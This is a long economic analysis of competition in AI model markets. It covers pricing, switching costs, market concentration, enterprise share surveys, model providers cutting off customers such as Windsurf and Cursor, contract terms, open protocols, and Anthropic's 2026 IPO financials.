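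One reason to doubt the tests is that failed attempts also cost money. The expected cost of a completed task is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. Suppose a model costs $3 per million tokens, uses 4 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time. Each success costs $12/0.4, or $30. With a model that costs $15 per million tokens, uses 1.5 million per attempt and succeeds 90 percent of the time, each success costs $22.50/0.9, or $25, and there are fewer failures to deal with.

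PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) makes this argument about agents. In July 2026, list prices per million output tokens ranged from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Claude Mythos 5. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*, Anthropic earned more from tokens that month than any competitor, despite its higher prices. If customers pay more because a model finishes more of their work, the premium resembles the rent on the best land in Ricardo's theory, and it lasts only until someone offers an equally good model for less.

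Customers may also trust a familiar brand, worry about where a model comes from, or find it expensive to switch. Nagle and Yue could not separate these causes. The distinction matters because a premium that rests on switching costs can last after the model is no longer better.

### Switching and multihoming

In the Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. But for most of these firms, one model accounted for more than 90 percent of usage. Demirer and colleagues interpret this pattern as experimentation.

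The figures don't show how many firms used models from rival companies. Most of the popular models on Azure came from OpenAI, so a firm that used two models may have bought both from the same developer. A firm that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear to use only one model. A firm with 95 percent of its usage on one model may still be able to switch. If it regularly tests alternatives, its supplier has to keep price and quality attractive, just as the threat of entry can restrain the leader in a contestable market.

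Changing models can take one line of code on OpenRouter, but customers often stay with old models. *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, the MIT FutureTech research group's account of a workshop on the economics of AI, suggests that testing a new model may be expensive, that firms may have built their applications around the old one, or that the two models may be good at different things.

Rapid turnover can discourage switching. Suppose a firm could save $70,000 a year by changing models, but rewriting its instructions and checking the results would cost $50,000. The change would pay for itself in less than nine months. But if the firm expects a better model to replace the new one after six months, it would save only $35,000 before repeating the work, so it may do better to wait.

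Even hosts selling the same open-weight model have some protection from price competition. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host that cut its price by 10 percent gained about 11 percent more usage. If customers regarded the hosts as identical and switched at once, a small discount would attract nearly all of them, but hosts differ in speed and reliability. The estimate measures day-to-day reactions, so customers may respond more strongly over several months.

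Agents could raise switching costs, since a firm has to connect them to its files, software and approval rules. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a VentureBeat survey from August. Among 162 firms that named a main platform for coordinating agents, 33 percent chose OpenAI's, 24 percent Google's and 11 percent Anthropic's. Of the 45 firms that used Anthropic's platform, only 17 made it their main one. The sample is small, but the results suggest a firm can buy most of its tokens from one company and build its agents on another's platform.

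### Models turn over faster than companies

When a new model displaces an old one, the old model's maker may lose nothing, because it may have made both. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose. Usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was barely affected. Similarly, Apple sells fewer old iPhones when it releases a new one, but it keeps its place in the market.

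Companies also lost the lead on OpenRouter in 2025, though less often than models did. Anthropic's share peaked at about 50 percent early in the year, Google's reached just over 40 percent by midyear, and xAI took first place after releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model, in late August. Some of these changes reflect new business more than customers leaving. If total usage doubles while Google's customers use the same amount as before, Google's share halves without any of them leaving.

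The market was also more concentrated within particular uses than overall. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares. Four equal companies would score 2,500 and a monopoly 10,000. Programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation came close to 8,000. A company may therefore have few rivals for a particular job even if it has many across the whole market.

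In surveys of larger businesses, the leader changes more slowly. The best-known series comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter. Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* draws on a September 2026 survey of about 400 American business decision-makers. The table also includes the firm's earlier figures, including those for 2023 and 2024 quoted by the programmer Willison (2024) and those for mid-2025 from Menlo Ventures (2025).

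| Date | What Menlo measured | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Enterprise market share | 50% | 12% | not given |
| 2024 | Enterprise market share | 34% | 24% | not given |
| Mid-2025 | Usage | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| Late 2025 | API spending | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| September 2026 | API spending | 31% | 55% | 9% |

OpenAI lost its early lead within about two years, so arriving first did not secure this part of the market. Google's share fell by more than half in a single year. But the market became more concentrated. The sum of the squares of the three companies' shares rose from 2,770 in late 2025 to 4,067 in September 2026, which is equivalent to going from nearly four equal companies to about two and a half. The three companies' combined share of all business spending on deploying AI, including applications, rose from 50 to 69 percent.

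Other surveys differ on which company leads. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, from the venture capital firm a16z, put OpenAI first with about 56 percent of business spending on models. It also found that Anthropic was gaining and that buyers expected this to continue in 2026. The results may differ partly because of what each survey counts, since a company can buy OpenAI's models through an API or as ChatGPT subscriptions for its staff. Each survey comes from an investor that owns shares in the company ranked first. Both found Anthropic gaining on OpenAI, and that finding is better supported than either survey's exact percentages.

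### ChatGPT's hold on consumers

OpenAI has kept its lead in consumer chatbots much better. According to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of the roughly 76 billion sessions on six leading chatbots in September 2026, almost four years after its release.

Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, gave a much lower figure in June and reported that Gemini was gaining. Constantin (2026), in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, also described a growing market splitting among more products. Market share depends on what one counts. If 100 people each open ChatGPT eight times a week and Gemini twice, ChatGPT has 80 percent of the sessions but only half of the user accounts. Counts of visits to chatbot sites and apps may also miss people who use Gemini inside other Google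 products.

ChatGPT clearly leads among consumers, but its exact share is unclear. Consumers can easily use several chatbots at once (multihoming) because most have a free version, and a user who already has two apps on their phone can gradually move from one to the other.

### Economies of scale

The oldest argument that leading AI companies will stay ahead is based on the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that a developer pays a very large sum to train a model and relatively little each time someone uses it, so the company with the most customers can spread the training cost most widely. It can also sell one model for many purposes, from editing text to finding errors in code.

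Suppose AI developers together earn $12 billion a year after paying to run their models, and each must spend $2 billion a year on training to stay competitive. The market can then support six developers. If training costs triple and these earnings double, it can support only four ($24 billion / $6 billion). If training costs triple and earnings grow fivefold, it can support ten ($60 billion / $6 billion).

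Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing for the leading models had roughly tripled each year. Menlo estimates that business spending on AI grew faster, rising 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026. Menlo also calculates that there was $1.70 of revenue for every dollar spent on developing models that year. This figure leaves out the cost of running the models and includes revenue of application companies that don't train any, so it isn't a profit margin.

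The evidence on entry is mixed. The number of closed-model developers on OpenRouter stopped growing in 2025, as the argument would predict, and large training costs kept out companies without billions of dollars. But those costs did not protect OpenAI from xAI, which the billionaire Elon Musk founded in March 2023. Within 17 months, xAI had one of the three highest-rated models.

Korinek and Vipra also warned that fierce competition could be temporary. In 2024 the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Many early internet platforms also lost money before one or a few survivors earned monopoly profits. If AI follows the same course, low prices now are weak evidence about prices after a shakeout. But network effects are much weaker in AI, since a person using ChatGPT gains little when someone else joins.

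### Learning from users

Learning from users' data could give a popular model some of the advantage that a platform gets from network effects. More users provide more examples of what people want and where the model fails, which the developer can use to improve it and attract more users. The OECD warns that such feedback could strengthen first movers, citing *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* (2025), by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, among other works. In their theoretical research, Hagiu and Wright distinguish using customers' data to improve a product for everyone from using one customer's data to improve it for that customer.

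Data that improve the product for everyone may help a rival more than the leader if each extra example improves it less than the one before. Suppose a model's error rate is 10 percent divided by the square root of its users in millions. A leader with 4 million users has an error rate of 5 percent, and a rival with 1 million has 10 percent. If each gains a million users, the leader's rate falls to about 4.5 percent and the rival's to about 7.1 percent, which narrows the gap from 5 percentage points to about 2.6. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans for the general result and add that user data are not the main source of improvement in foundation models.

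The International Center for Law & Economics argues that there is little evidence for network effects from data, and the Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* calls regulators' concern about generative AI overstated. Both organisations generally favour less intervention in markets. A lack of studies also doesn't prove that the effect is small.

Market shares provide a better test of whether learning from users creates a lasting lead. ChatGPT has had far more consumer conversations to learn from than Claude, yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Menlo's survey of businesses, so a large stock of ordinary conversations evidently did not guarantee the best model for business work. Programming data may be more valuable because a developer can check whether the code ran. According to Menlo, sales of AI companies' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. If learning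 from users does create a lasting lead, it may therefore appear first in coding agents.

### Stored personal history

A chatbot that remembers a user's projects, family and preferences gives better answers than an equally capable one without that information. Suppose a rival's chatbot is worth $5 a month more than ChatGPT to a new user, but someone with two years of ChatGPT conversations would lose $8 a month in convenience by switching, until the rival's chatbot had as much information about them. That person stays with ChatGPT even though the rival's product is better.

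This switching cost differs from a network effect because one person's history does not attract other users. New users also have no history to lose, so rivals can compete for them on equal terms. These newcomers matter more while the market is growing. Sessions across the six chatbots rose by 37 percent in the year to September 2026, though some of that growth came from existing users.

Stored history could explain ChatGPT's large share of sessions by keeping people from leaving, but habit and a famous name could explain it equally well, and ChatGPT was already far ahead before it had much memory of its users. A clearer test would be whether people with long histories leave less often than equally frequent users who have turned memory off. Stored history has less effect on businesses that use an API, because they usually keep their own records and send the relevant parts with each request.

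### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra describe a further advantage that earlier platforms did not have. AI models can write code and help with research, so the company with the best model may also be the fastest at building the next one. If two companies start level and one improves its models by 10 percent a month while the other improves its models by 8 percent, the first will be about 55 percent ahead after two years. The lead could keep growing as long as further progress does not become much harder, and in the extreme case one company would pull far ahead of all the others.

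The public record up to early 2026 doesn't show this happening. In September 2023 GPT-4 was clearly ahead. In blind comparisons by users, Anthropic briefly took the lead in March 2024, and Google overtook OpenAI that August before OpenAI regained first place with an update. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and users in the blind comparisons preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 percent of the time. Demirer and colleagues found that the lead on standard tests changed hands more often later in their data, which ran to December 2025.

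If companies were falling behind for good, they would not keep returning to the top of public rankings. However, these rankings might not show a growing lead if a company gives its best model to its own researchers and delays releasing it. The advantage of using better models for research may also have been too small to notice in 2024, and could grow as models do more of the research.

Leading the rankings also doesn't guarantee sales. The OECD found that the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight in about three years, and that each usually stayed in this group for only a few months. Meanwhile, most business spending went to three companies.

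### Chinese open-weight models

The open-weight models that American businesses spent most on in late 2026 were Chinese. If open-weight models still catch up with the best closed ones within months, as Nagle and Yue found in 2025, competition from them limits what companies can charge for closed models that are no longer new. It has less effect on prices for work where customers need the newest model.

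American businesses have adopted open-weight models quickly but spend little on them. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article about Menlo's survey from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that businesses' use of open-weight models grew 22.5-fold in a year, compared with 12.1-fold for closed models. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11 to 19 percent. Their average price fell to $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models, so they received only 4 percent of the spending.

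Chinese models took 89 percent of that open-weight spending, or about 3.6 percent of what American businesses spent on all models. Kimi, from China's Moonshot, had 61 percent of the open-weight total and Meta's Llama had 7 percent. In mid-2025 Llama led open-weight models in Menlo's data, with 9 percent of all business usage, while China's DeepSeek had 1 percent. Leadership has therefore changed at least as fast among open-weight models as among closed ones.

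Open-weight models have more influence than spending on them suggests, because a cheap open model can hold down the price of a closed one even for customers who never use the open model. Some firms build their own products on open-weight models. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, started from a Chinese model and trained it further. Only 10 percent of the developers in Menlo's survey trained models further in this way, up from 6 percent in 2025, and most of those who did relied on outside partners.

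A firm that has trained an open-weight model further may find it expensive to switch, because it would have to repeat that work on the new model. But it does not need the developer's permission to keep running the copy it has downloaded, whereas a firm that uses a closed model depends on continued access.

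## How AI model companies treat the businesses built on them

Many businesses build products on an AI model owned by another company, which can raise the price, withdraw the model or sell a competing product. For example, when a lawyer types a question into a legal research program, the program might add relevant court decisions, send everything to Claude through Anthropic's API and display the reply. The program's maker controls the documents, the instructions and the interface, but Anthropic controls the model and has also sold legal tools since February 2026.

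Few startups could replace a provider's model with their own, because training a comparable one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 class at Y Combinator, a startup incubator, had built their businesses around AI. Nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

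Model companies have a financial reason to compete with the businesses built on their models. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that rival models are becoming so similar that selling access to them may bring little profit, and that model companies therefore turn to applications to help pay for their data centres.

Depending on a model company can be expensive even when that company is not trying to compete with its customers. According to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), hundreds of applications faced costly changes when OpenAI altered how programs accessed GPT-3.5.

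### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let customers build Claude into products they sell, but forbid using it "to build a competing product or service" without Anthropic's express approval. OpenAI's business agreement and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* have narrower bans.

| Terms | What a customer may not do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Use the service to build a competing product or service, including a competing AI model |
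| OpenAI, June 2025 | Use the model's output to develop competing AI models, apart from a permitted exception |
| Google, April 2025 | Use the service to develop competing models |

Anthropic is the only major model company whose policy wording supports disconnecting competing applications, although Brookings says all of them have policies that let them do so. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to consumers, still mentioned only competing models in September 2026. A coding tool can compete with OpenAI's Codex without breaking OpenAI's rule, as long as its maker doesn't use OpenAI's output to train a rival model. The distinction between competing applications and competing models matters less as applications mature, because successful ones often start training their own models.

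Anthropic's ban can also expand without a change in wording. When Anthropic released its legal and financial tools, some of its customers became competitors.

Anthropic's standard terms let it drop a customer for any reason with 30 days' notice, even if the customer doesn't compete with it. It can raise its published prices on the same notice. If it reasonably believes a customer has broken the rule on competing products, it can suspend access immediately, and it accepts no liability for the customer's lost profits. Customers get some protection from copying, because Anthropic may not train models on what they send to Claude or receive from it. Large customers can negotiate their own contracts.

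### Whom Anthropic cut off

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Windsurf said it had received less than five days' notice. It removed the affected models from its free plan and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25 percent discount, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*.

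Brookings points to another possible motive. Anthropic had released a coding tool, Claude Code, that February and was selling it to the customers Windsurf wanted. Later events fit Kaplan's explanation better. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* recounts that Windsurf's team went to Google and the company went to Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools. Windsurf then regained access to Claude, even though it still competed with Claude Code.

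In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety, and called such comparisons standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for safety tests and benchmarks.

In January 2026, Anthropic blocked Elon Musk's xAI from using Claude. Engineers at xAI had been using it through Cursor, which offers models from several developers. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff that Cursor had said Anthropic was applying this policy to all its major competitors.

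Anthropic is not publicly known to have cut off an independent company merely because its application competed with Claude Code. Ramzanali and Wheeler call the Windsurf decision a "kill switch" used against a competing application, but Windsurf was about to join a rival model developer, and OpenAI and xAI were already rival developers. Anthropic's policy still hurts independent startups, because OpenAI will pay less for a coding company that would lose access to Claude when it is sold.

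### Subscriptions and outside tools

Anthropic has also made outside tools more expensive to use than its own. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price up to a usage limit, while API customers pay for every token. Separate consumer terms cover individual subscriptions, including the use of Claude Code through them.

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside coding programs that used subscribers' logins while posing as Claude Code. An Anthropic engineer said these programs produced unusual traffic and made faults hard to diagnose. In April the company stopped letting subscribers use their normal allowance in outside agent tools, saying it had not designed subscriptions for such heavy use. People could still connect outside tools with a paid API key, which AI Hackers' *Anthropic API terms* describes as fully supported.

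Suppose a programmer's work would cost $600 a month through the API, but a $200 subscription covers it in Claude Code. An outside tool using the API would have to be worth $400 a month more to this programmer than Claude Code, even if its maker charged nothing. The discount can therefore weaken a competitor that still has full access to Claude. It may also have an ordinary commercial explanation. A subscription can cover its costs if many people use much less than their limit, but automated tools may run all day.

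### Cursor's suppliers and its new owner

Cursor grew quickly while its main suppliers were competing with it. The company started in 2022 and relied on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The researcher who coined "vibe coding" in early 2025 had been using Cursor with Claude Sonnet, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). Cursor's annual revenue, projected from its latest sales, was $200 million in April 2025, two months after Anthropic released Claude Code. A year later it was $3 billion, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*.

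Cursor's revenue overstates its success, because the company used much of that revenue to pay for other companies' models. By early 2026, Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools. In March, Fortune (2026) suggested that Cursor might be falling behind.

Cursor tried to depend less on its suppliers by training its own models. It built one on Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model. Tunguz, an investor, called that choice practical rather than ideological. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B* cited reports that Cursor had trained a later model, Composer 3, from scratch. Training at that scale takes enormous computing power, and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI early in 2026, had plenty of it.

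In April SpaceX announced that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it (Deccan Chronicle, *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race*, 2026). In June it chose to buy the company with its own shares. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that the sale was complete and described SpaceX's Grok 4.6 model as an early example of what the two could build together.

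SpaceX's price for Cursor was about 20 times Cursor's annual revenue. A buyer would have had little reason to pay so much if model companies could take all the profit from applications that use their models. But SpaceX was paying with highly valued shares, and it also gained engineers and a way to sell Grok to programmers.

Two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI said it would end Cursor's contract. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed to shut off access on November 12, giving 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for. Cursor would not get OpenAI's new models, starting with Astra. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow OpenAI's terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had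 admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

OpenAI's explanation is consistent with its ban on training competing models, since SpaceX develops Grok. But OpenAI also stood to gain if programmers left Cursor for Codex, and we can't tell from its public statement which motive mattered more. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, wrote that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business" (Gear Live (2026)). He also said the companies were in talks (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*).

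The immediate damage to Cursor looked small. Cursor estimated that OpenAI's models handled about 5 percent of its model traffic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. That figure may understate their importance for difficult work, since a coding tool also makes many small requests that a cheap model can handle. Users could still connect their own OpenAI accounts, but they would pay OpenAI for every token on top of Cursor's price. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warned that some of Cursor's most convenient features would not work with a user's own account.

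Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. In January it had blocked xAI from using Claude there, but xAI's parent company, SpaceX, now owned Cursor. Anthropic had also come to depend on SpaceX for computing power. In May it agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which gave it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips (Axios, *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, 2026). According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

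The research firm IDC (2026) suggests that Anthropic's support for Cursor may reflect the value of this computing power. Anthropic also had other reasons to keep supplying Cursor, which was a large, long-standing customer. But if Anthropic cut Cursor off, SpaceX could retaliate in a way a small startup could not.

### Access to the strongest models

A supplier can also disadvantage a customer by withholding its best model, as OpenAI planned to do to Cursor with Astra. Last year's model is a poor substitute if a rival's coding tool finishes more tasks because it has a newer one.

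Model companies sometimes restrict access for safety reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. Those organisations gained an early advantage, but that doesn't mean Anthropic intended to handicap the rest.

Governments can interrupt access too. In June 2026, following a government order, Anthropic suspended customers' use of its latest models three days after releasing them to the public, according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. A business that can switch to another supplier's model is better protected against all of these interruptions than one that relies on a single supplier's promise.

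### Apps and purchases inside ChatGPT

API charges depend on how much a business uses the model, while an app store's commission depends on what the business charges its customers. Suppose an application costs $20 a month and uses $8 worth of model access. If its maker doubles the price, the model company still gets $8, while a 30 percent commission would rise from $6 to $12.

Charging a commission is more practical when the model company also supplies the customers. OpenAI's first attempt at a marketplace was the GPT Store, which opened in January 2024 and offered customised versions of ChatGPT. Users had already made more than 3 million of them. OpenAI promised to pay American creators according to how much people used their work, and began testing payments with a small group that March. It had not introduced a general payment scheme by October 2025, when it turned to a different kind of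 product.

That month OpenAI let outside companies, including Spotify and Booking.com, offer apps inside ChatGPT, which then had about 800 million weekly users. Someone planning a trip could search for hotels without leaving the conversation. OpenAI's *Plugin terms* allow it to refuse or remove any app at any time for any reason. They also forbid app makers from using the requests they receive from ChatGPT to develop competing models.

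OpenAI had begun charging for purchases a week earlier, when it let American users buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. Merchants on Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, were to pay OpenAI 4 percent of each sale, or $2 on a $50 shirt. That rate was low, but Apple's App Store takes no commission on clothes. In March 2026, however, OpenAI began letting merchants use their own checkouts and shifted its focus to helping people find products.

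OpenAI at first did not let apps sell digital goods, the source of Apple's commission, so by the spring of 2026 it had not established a fee like Apple's. It may earn more from advertising, which it began testing in ChatGPT in February 2026. Sellers might pay a great deal for a prominent place in an answer if many shoppers looked nowhere else, but for now shoppers can easily use a search engine or go straight to a shop's website.

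### Open protocols

Connecting an assistant to a company's files or sales records once required a separate program for each combination of assistant and data source. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a published set of rules for these connections that any assistant or outside service can follow. Connecting five assistants to 100 services would take 500 programs without a shared protocol but only 105 with one, because each assistant and each service needs just one program.

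OpenAI and Google announced support for the Model Context Protocol in the spring of 2025, and that December Anthropic transferred it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. A business that uses the protocol can keep its connections to tools and data when it changes models, which makes switching easier. It still has to rewrite its instructions and check the new model's work.

OpenAI built ChatGPT's apps on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside services. A hotel company can therefore reuse much of its app's code in another assistant. But the protocol gives nobody a right to use a model or reach an assistant's users, and OpenAI still decides whether the app appears in ChatGPT. Model companies also have a commercial reason to support the protocol, because it makes outside services cheaper to connect, and an assistant that works with more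 services is worth more to its users. Joel Spolsky called this strategy commoditising a product's complements.

### Would a rule of equal treatment help?

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, has proposed banning model companies from discriminating unreasonably among customers in similar positions. Ramzanali, who directs its AI work, and Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, want to bar unjust differences in price, speed and quality. Their proposal would also stop a model company from cutting off a customer for competing with it or using a customer's data to copy that customer's product. They compare models to railways and telephone networks, which American law required to serve customers without discrimination.

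Brookings supports such a rule but also gives the best argument that businesses may not need it. A cut-off does little harm if the customer can buy an equally good model elsewhere. In March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sold strong models for coding, and Chinese open-weight models were a cheaper alternative.

Suppose an application earns its model supplier $40 million a year in profit, and the supplier would earn $100 million a year if all the application's customers moved to its own product. The supplier profits from cutting off the application only if more than 40 percent of them move. If the application can switch to a similar model, perhaps 10 percent will move, so the supplier loses $40 million a year and gains $10 million. If no other model is good enough, 70 percent might move, and the supplier earns $30 million more a year than before.

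Windsurf and Cursor both had other models to offer when they lost one, which supports the view that cut-offs often fail. IDC adds that losing OpenAI gives SpaceX a stronger reason to turn Grok into a serious competitor. Having other models to offer would protect a business less if one company's model became much better than the rest. Even when good alternatives exist, they give less protection to a small startup that has 30 days to rebuild and retest its product.

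A rule of equal treatment would be hardest to apply to companies that make both applications and models. If it protected only independent application makers, Anthropic could still have refused to supply OpenAI and xAI, and perhaps Windsurf once a sale to OpenAI was close. If it also protected rival model developers, OpenAI might have to supply Astra to a company that it suspects of using the answers to train Grok. Regulators would also have to decide whether a Claude Code subscriber and a business using the API are in similar positions. They would have to judge whether a safety restriction is genuine too, and Apple's security defence of the App Store raises a similar problem.

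American antitrust law offers little help to a company that loses access to an AI model. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist generally has no duty to deal with its rivals, and no single company has a monopoly on AI models. Brookings therefore thinks that a remedy would need a new law and that the current Congress is unlikely to pass one.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act applies only to listed types of service. The list includes operating systems, search engines and virtual assistants, but has no category for foundation models. Ramzanali and Wheeler reported in May 2026 that the European Commission had decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services.

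The Act's duties can still affect AI products that depend on a platform it already covers. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. This could help another assistant work properly on an Android phone, but it would not oblige Anthropic to keep selling Claude to a startup.

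## Who earns the profit in the AI supply chain

Anthropic can end a startup's access to its models with 30 days' notice, but it rents most of the computers that run Claude from larger companies, some of which sell competing models. The profit from an AI product could therefore go to the application developer, the model company, the cloud company that rents out the computers, or the chipmaker.

### Why inventors need other people's assets

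In 1986, David Teece, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to explain why inventors often earn less than their imitators. His article, *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, used the CT scanner as an example. EMI, a British music and electronics company, sold the first one, but General Electric already had the sales and service staff that hospitals relied on. EMI soon lost its lead and later left the business.

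Teece argued that who profits from an invention depends on how easily rivals can copy it and on who controls its complementary assets. These are the other things the invention needs to earn money, such as a factory or a sales force. Suppose customers will pay $100 for a device that costs $40 to make. If the inventor has a strong patent and ten factories can make the device, the factories compete for the work and charge about $40, so the inventor keeps about $60. If anyone can copy the design but only one factory can make it, the factory's owner can keep the $60.

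An inventor can safely lease an asset that many suppliers offer, but Teece recommended owning an asset that is scarce and specialised, if the inventor can afford it.

### The forecast for AI

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied Teece's argument to AI in 2024. They expected patents and secrecy to do little to keep new companies out for long. But they predicted that established companies' control of complementary assets would produce a highly concentrated market, with most newcomers building applications on the leaders' models. They described six such assets:

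- computing power for training
- the ability to run a model quickly and cheaply for customers
- procedures for safety and governance
- tests and measures of a model's performance
- large amounts of training data that are not public
- learning from users

They thought a "rogue" technology giant offered the best hope of avoiding this outcome. Such a company might give its models away, as Meta was then doing, to help its other products or attract researchers.

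The market for model APIs has become concentrated. In Menlo's September 2026 survey, three companies received 95 percent of American businesses' spending on them. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which led that survey, were newcomers that had rented their computing power from established companies. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

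Computing power was scarce, but no single company controlled it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all wanted Anthropic's business, so none of them could limit Anthropic to making applications. The cost of computing power still kept out anyone who couldn't raise billions of dollars.

The other assets seem to have been weaker barriers. Dozens of hosts can run open-weight models for customers, many performance tests are public, and Reddit has sold access to its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among businesses despite ChatGPT's huge store of conversations. Azoulay and his colleagues were right that free models would depend on companies with their own reasons for releasing them, but by 2026 the leading free models came from Chinese companies.

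### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the financial disclosure required before a public share sale, was filed on October 26 and shows how much a leading model company earns and whom it pays. The company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses were slightly higher than revenue, leaving an operating loss of $693 million (Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

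The net loss was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but about $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar financing, rather than from spending. The investors' right to turn those notes into shares became more valuable as Anthropic did.

Anthropic also reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, or about 10 percent of revenue. This measure leaves out the cost of shares given to staff and of non-cash charitable contributions.

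| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss under standard accounting rules | −0.69 |
| Shares given to staff, added back | about 2.2 |
| Charitable contributions, added back | about 0.1 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 1.62 |

Nearly all of the difference is stock pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts it at $2.2 billion for a staff of about 5,300. Stock pay is a cost to shareholders even though it uses no cash, because they own a smaller part of the company each time it issues new shares. If Anthropic stopped giving shares to its researchers, it would have to pay them more cash or lose some of them. The operating loss is therefore the better guide to whether the business covered its costs.

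Neither figure shows what Anthropic earns on a typical request to Claude. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half, but most of that paid for research and development. Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The computing cost of serving customers was therefore under $3 billion, compared with $16.3 billion of revenue. Claude looks very profitable before counting the cost of developing the next model, but a model company that stopped developing new models would soon lose customers.

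### The November amendment

Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but it had an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Its adjusted margin fell from 19 to 15 percent (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Anthropic attributed its $567 million third-quarter operating loss to buying $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

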